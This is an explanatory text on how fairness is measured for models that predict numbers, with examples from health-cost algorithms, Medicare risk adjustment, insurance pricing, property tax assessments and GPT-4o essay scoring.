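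In the salary example, signals below 45 are more common in group 1 and signals above 45 are more common in group 2. Someone with a signal of 44 ranks near the top of the excess for group 1, and the rule predicts about 58. Someone with a signal of 46 ranks near the bottom of the excess for group 2, and the rule predicts about 32. Raising the signal by two points therefore lowers the predicted salary by about $27,000.

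## Health spending, insurance premiums, property values and essay scores

People who build or regulate models that predict numbers rarely require equal outcome or equal opportunity in full. They usually compare averages, errors or ratios. A model's fairness often depends more on what it predicts than on which comparison they choose.

| Task | Recorded value | What the prediction affects | Usual comparison |
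|---|---|---|---|
| Health spending | Cost of a person's care | Who gets extra care, or what an insurer receives | Average errors by group, or illness at the same score |
| Insurance premiums | Cost of a customer's claims | The price of cover | Premiums with expected claims |
| Property values | Sale price | Property tax, or the size of a mortgage | Assessed value with sale price |
| Essay scores | A human rater's score | A grade | Score differences, overall and at the same human score |

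### Using cost to find sick patients

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so many systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

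The recorded value is a patient's total medical cost in a year. The algorithm predicts it from the previous year's insurance claims and does not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

A check for equal outcome would have raised little concern. The average score was at the 50th percentile for white patients and the 52nd for Black patients. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those above the 97th percentile, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify automatically.

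The cost predictions were accurate for both groups too. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing patients' illness instead of their cost. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

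This comparison holds the prediction fixed, so it resembles sufficiency with illness in place of cost. Equal opportunity would instead compare the scores of equally ill patients. Black patients in the sample had more chronic conditions overall, 1.9 compared with 1.2. If a score treated equally ill patients alike but measured illness imprecisely, Black patients would therefore still be sicker on average than other patients with the same score, as with the signal-only rule in the salary example.

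Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than for white patients with the same specific conditions. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to score Black patients lower than equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including barriers to care such as transport and work, and Black patients' lower trust in the health care system.

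### What changing the label did

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different quantity. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Predicted quantity | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
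| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, without a fairness constraint in any of the models. The highest-risk group then accounted for less of the total cost but more of the illness.

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used each patient's actual number of conditions, which no model has in advance, so 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

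The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. An experimental version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Doctors' judgment corrected much less of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, while choosing those with the highest predicted number of conditions would have given 26.9 per cent.

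Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) later audited the errors in more detail in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* They used synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, and converted the cost score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was almost exactly right, at 1.35 conditions compared with an actual average of 1.36. But the converted score underpredicted by 0.78 conditions in a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the records, and overpredicted in the four healthier groups.

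The score underpredicted Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'. Part of this gap arose because 49 per cent of Black patients' records, compared with 33 per cent of white patients', were in the sickest group, where the score was too low for everyone. However, a gap of 0.61 remained within that group, so the different mix of patients cannot explain the whole gap.

Modenesi and colleagues also trained two simple regressions that differed only in their label. Predicting illness instead of cost narrowed the racial gap by 0.47 conditions, leaving 0.13. The cost model also overpredicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which a check by race would have missed. These results describe the synthetic records and may not match the original patients.

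*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a similar effect, using a measure based on how well models learn from each group's data. The difference between Black and white high-risk patients was 0.47 when risk was defined by total cost, but close to zero when it was defined by chronic conditions. Differences remained among lower-risk patients.

### Paying insurers for sicker customers

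Health spending formulas also determine how much money insurers receive. If insurers received the same payment for every customer, they would lose money on sick people and have a reason to avoid them. *Risk adjustment* pays insurers more for customers who are likely to cost more. *Identifying Undercompensated Groups Defined By Multiple Attributes in Risk Adjustment* (2021) describes the formula that Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, has used since 2004 to pay private plans. The formula predicts a year's spending from age, sex and the previous year's diagnoses.

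The usual fairness test compares average errors. If a formula predicts $8,000 for people who cost $10,000 on average, insurers lose an average of $2,000 per person. Insurers can discourage these people from enrolling, for example by covering fewer of the drugs they need.

In *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, Zink and Rose applied this test to people with mental health or substance use disorders. In their sample of 100,000 privately insured Americans, people with these disorders cost an average of $11,520 a year, compared with $5,880 for everyone else. Zink and Rose rejected equal outcome because paying insurers the same average amount for both groups would have made the first group very unprofitable.

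An ordinary regression underpredicted spending for the group by $1,872 per person. Adding an indicator for the disorders to the formula would remove this average error, but it could also encourage insurers and doctors to change how they treat or diagnose people. Zink and Rose instead kept the existing variables and required the group's average prediction to equal its average spending:

(1/n) Σ Ŷ = (1/n) Σ Y,

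where both sums cover the *n* people in the group.

| | Ordinary regression | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, people with the disorders | −$1,872 | −$46 |
| Average error, everyone else | $293 | $4 |
| Share of variance explained (R²) | 12.9% | 12.4% |

The constraint removed 98 per cent of the underpayment, and the typical size of an error (the root mean squared error) rose by about 0.3 per cent. The increase was small because spending varies enormously between individuals, and neither formula predicts most of that variation.

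The average does not show who within the group gets the extra money. About 14 per cent of the sample had a mental health or substance use diagnosis, but the formula's own categories would have identified only 2.6 per cent. The constrained formula increased the payment for schizophrenia by 180 per cent. It probably pays too much for some people with diagnoses it recognises, to make up for paying too little for others in the group.

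The small loss of accuracy also depends on the data. In one simulation with 1,000 people and a formula that left out relevant variables, the constraint reduced R² from 10.4 per cent to −8.8 per cent. A negative value means that predicting the average for everybody would have been more accurate. Zink and Rose's alternative, which penalises underpayment instead of forbidding it, balanced accuracy and fairness better in several simulations, but too large a penalty made predictions far worse.

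Constraints of this kind can also use information that will never be available for the payment formula. According to *Risk Adjustment in Health Insurance Markets*, researchers have removed average errors for groups that they could identify only from surveys, without surveying the whole population. The same method can reduce overpayment for healthy groups.

### When recorded spending is too low

Comparing average errors assumes that recorded spending is the right target. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) examined this assumption in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, using data on 4.4 million Medicare patients. They estimated a formula close to the official one and compared its predictions with recorded spending.

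| Group | Recorded spending | Prediction minus recorded spending | Extra payment in the proposed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | $9,043 | −$448 | $300 |
| Asian or Other Pacific Islander | $5,868 | $1,513 | $604 |
| Black | $7,734 | $691 | $518 |
| Hispanic | $6,550 | $1,088 | $513 |
| Non-Hispanic white | $8,557 | −$129 | None |

To bring average errors to zero, an auditor would cut the payment for each Black patient by $691. But people who have trouble getting care spend less on it than they need to, so some of the apparent overpayment may reflect poor access in the past.

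Reitsma and colleagues therefore estimated what other groups would spend if they had the same access to care as white patients. They fitted a regression to white patients only, using age, sex, county, disability and the number of diagnosed conditions, and applied it to everyone else. Using these estimates as the target raises payments for Black patients from $691 to $1,209 above recorded spending.

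The regression explained 12.7 per cent of the variance, and meeting all four targets lowered that figure by less than 0.1 percentage points. One method constrained the regression, as Zink and Rose did, and so raised payments for conditions that are more common in the four groups. The other added a fixed amount for each member of a group and subtracted a fixed amount for each white patient. This method requires knowing each person's race when the plan is paid.

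The targets come from matching Black patients to white patients with the same number of diagnoses. If Black patients are also less likely to get a diagnosis, this method underestimates their needs. The extra money goes to insurers, who may not spend it on better access. Reitsma and colleagues present the targets as examples and recommend wide consultation before anyone adopts them.

### Three standards for an insurance premium

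In insurance, the recorded value is the cost of a customer's claims, and the insurer bases the premium on the predicted cost. A small example shows why three plausible standards conflict. Suppose low-mileage drivers have a 10 per cent chance of a $3,000 claim each year, and high-mileage drivers a 20 per cent chance. The insurer charges each driver the expected cost of their claims, which is $300 for low mileage and $600 for high mileage. Men and women with the same mileage have the same risk, but 70 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men drive low mileages.

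| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims | $390 | $480 |
| Average premium | $390 | $480 |
| Average premium among drivers who claim | $438 | $525 |
| Average premium among drivers who do not claim | $383 | $471 |

Premiums match expected claims, and men and women with the same mileage pay the same. Equal outcome still fails because men pay $90 more on average. Equal opportunity fails because men pay more, on average, than women with the same claims. Accidents are partly bad luck, so two drivers who each claim $3,000 may have had very different risks at the start of the year. Men who claim are more likely to have high mileage than women who claim, so their premiums tend to be higher.

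Sufficiency holds in this example but can fail in others. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes a customer with two permitted characteristics, X₁ and X₂, and a protected one, *D*. All three are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Given X₁ and X₂, claims have a mean of X₁ and a variance of 1 + X₂², whatever the value of *D*. The natural premium, before adding a fixed amount to make it positive, is therefore X₁. This premium is calculated without *D*, and using *D* would not make it more accurate.

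In the insurer's portfolio, *D* has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂, and the premium fails all three criteria:

- **Independence** fails because the premium is correlated with *D*.
- **Separation** fails because *D* still gives information about the premium once claims are known. Among customers with claims of 0, the variance of the premium is 0.604, but it is 0.520 among those who also have *D* equal to 0.
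- **Sufficiency** fails because *D* gives information about X₂, and so about how much claims vary at a given premium.

The failure of sufficiency is mild, because at every premium only the spread of claims depends on *D*, not their average.

Lindholm and colleagues argue that independence would force this insurer to charge everyone the same. This is true if the premium can depend only on X₁, but a premium of 0.988 × X₁ − 0.110 × X₂ is independent of *D* and raises the mean squared error only from 2 to 2.012, compared with 3 for a flat premium. Its drawback is that it uses X₂ only because X₂ is related to *D*, so people are charged according to something that has no effect on their expected claims.

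Their other objection is stronger. The correlations among one insurer's customers may differ from those among a competitor's, so under independence the two companies might have to charge different prices for identical risks.

### What the EU requires

In March 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the Test-Achats case that an exemption allowing insurers to charge men and women different premiums would end on 21 December 2012. Under new contracts since then, insurers must charge a man and a woman who are otherwise alike the same price, even if their expected claims differ.

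The ruling does not require men and women to pay the same on average, or even when their claims are equal. Lindholm and colleagues cite European Commission guidelines that allow insurers to use other risk factors even if these are correlated with sex. For example, a motor insurer can charge more for cars with powerful engines, although men are more likely to drive them.

Removing sex from the formula does not remove its influence. Suppose men in the mileage example now cost $100 more to insure than women at each mileage. If the two groups are the same size, an insurer that ignores sex will charge each driver the average cost at that mileage.

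| | Low mileage | High mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims, women | $300 | $600 |
| Expected claims, men | $400 | $700 |
| Premium that ignores sex | $336 | $667 |
| "Discrimination-free" premium | $350 | $650 |

High mileage adds $300 to expected claims for both sexes but about $330 to the premium that ignores sex. The extra $30 arises because a high-mileage driver is more likely to be a man. Actuaries call this *proxy discrimination*. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) warns that machine learning models often find variables that effectively reconstruct a protected attribute.

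Lindholm and colleagues' "discrimination-free" premium removes this effect by using the same mix of men and women at every mileage:

premium(x) = Σ_d P(D = d) × E[Y | X = x, D = d].

With equal numbers of men and women, each premium is halfway between the two expected costs. The difference in premium between mileages is then exactly $300. But women pay $440 on average and cost $390, while men pay $530 and cost $580. The premium therefore satisfies neither equal outcome nor equal average errors. An insurer also needs data on customers' sex to calculate it, even though sex does not affect what any individual pays.

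*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) extends this approach to several protected characteristics at once using a barycentre. The paper also cites new work that measures proxy discrimination by how sensitive the variance of prices is to it.

A fair prediction can still lead to an unfair price. Lindholm and colleagues point out that insurers adjust premiums for costs, risk and customers' willingness to pay. Two customers with the same expected claims may pay different prices because one is less likely to switch insurers. In Lindholm and colleagues' example, a margin based on the variance of claims would depend on X₂, which is strongly related to the protected characteristic.

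### Property assessments and sale prices

Most local governments in the United States tax homes according to an assessor's estimate of their value. Assessors check these estimates against the prices of recently sold homes. The *assessment ratio* is the assessed value divided by the sale price. If a $100,000 home is assessed at $110,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000, the ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and the owner of the cheaper home pays more tax per dollar of value.

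The *price-related differential*, a standard measure among assessors, divides the average ratio by the ratio of total assessments to total prices. In this example it is 1.0/0.933, or 1.07. The International Association of Assessing Officers recommends a value between 0.98 and 1.03. A higher value indicates that taxes are regressive, meaning that owners of cheaper homes pay more than their share.

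Like equal opportunity, this check compares predictions with recorded values. But equal opportunity compares only homes with the same price, so the two assessments above could satisfy it if the assessor treated all $100,000 homes alike and all $500,000 homes alike. Black owners would still pay more tax per dollar of value if their homes were cheaper on average.

Using data on 118 million American homes, Avenancio-León and Howard (2022) found in *The Assessment Gap* that Black and Hispanic residents faced a tax burden 10 to 13 per cent higher, relative to the market value of their homes, within the same tax jurisdiction. Just over half of the gap arose between neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood's characteristics affect market prices more than assessments, so homes in less sought-after areas tend to be assessed too high. Within neighbourhoods, differences in how often owners appealed and how often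 they won contributed to the gap. Basing assessments on local price indexes would have reduced the inequality by at least 55 to 70 per cent.

Sale prices measure value imprecisely, because a hurried seller may accept less and an eager buyer may pay more. Suppose true values average $300,000 with a standard deviation of $100,000, sale prices add random noise with a standard deviation of $30,000, and an assessor knows every true value. Homes that sell for $100,000 are then worth $116,500 on average, and those that sell for $500,000 are worth $483,500. Perfect assessments therefore look regressive, averaging about 17 per cent above the sale price for the first group and 3 per cent below it for the second.

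Noise distorts a comparison of groups' average ratios much less. In the same example, the average ratio is about 1.02 for homes worth $200,000 and 1.01 for homes worth $400,000. Random noise in prices is therefore unlikely to explain a racial gap of 10 per cent or more.

Mortgage lenders use similar models to estimate a home's value before lending against it. Gursoy and Kakadiaris mention racial and ethnic gaps in home appraisals as one reason to examine automated decisions. An estimate that is too high raises a homeowner's tax bill, but in lending the harmful mistake is usually an estimate that is too low, which can prevent a sale or a new mortgage.

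In 2024, six US federal agencies adopted a rule on *automated valuation models*, and the rule took effect on 1 October 2025. It applies when mortgage lenders and companies that package mortgages into securities use these models to value people's main homes. These companies must have policies to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect data from manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with anti-discrimination laws. The rule does not specify a fairness measure, so each company has to decide whether to compare average values, errors or ratios.

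### Essay scores from language models

When a computer grades an essay, the recorded value is normally a human rater's score. A testing organization can report the difference between two groups' average machine scores, which corresponds to mean parity. It can also report that difference among students with the same human score, which corresponds to equal opportunity for averages.

A third comparison uses the average difference between machine and human scores within each group. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), Williamson, Xi and Breyer of the testing organization ETS recommended investigating a group if this difference exceeds 0.1 standard deviations. Their test is a version of equal average errors.

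These comparisons can lead to different conclusions. In *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays* (2024), Johnson and Zhang, also of ETS, asked the language model GPT-4o to grade 13,121 essays by American school students on a scale from 1 to 6.

| | Human score | GPT-4o score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 3.7 | 2.8 | −0.9 |
| Asian American and Pacific Islander students | 4.3 | 3.2 | −1.1 |

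The model generally gave lower scores than the human raters, and the gap was larger for Asian American and Pacific Islander students. By the standard of equal average errors, this put them at a disadvantage. But their lead over the average student was 0.4 points with the model and 0.6 with human raters, so the model's scores were closer to equal outcome.

The averages do not show whether equal opportunity failed. Suppose the model's score depended only on the human score, rising by two thirds of a point for each extra point from the human rater. If a human score of 3.7 corresponded to a model score of 2.8, then 4.3 would correspond to 3.2. These are the averages in the table, even though the model would treat students with the same human score alike.

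A 2025 study by Yang, Raković and colleagues, *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias in Essay Scoring?*, used more than 25,000 argumentative essays. GPT-4o could infer, to some extent, whether an essay's author was a native English speaker. Its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it correctly identified them as non-native. Unusual grammar could both reveal that a student is not a native speaker and make an essay harder to grade, so this result does not prove that the model marked students down because of their background. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

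Testing organizations can correct a harsh or compressed scale by converting machine scores to match the average and spread of human scores. In Johnson and Zhang's data, the conversion

3.7 + 1.5 × (machine score − 2.8)

turns 2.8 into 3.7 and 3.2 into 4.3, which removes the difference in average errors. However, it would do so even if the model had marked Asian American students down for essays of the same quality. To detect that, the organization has to compare students with the same human score, and to allow for noise in the human scores.
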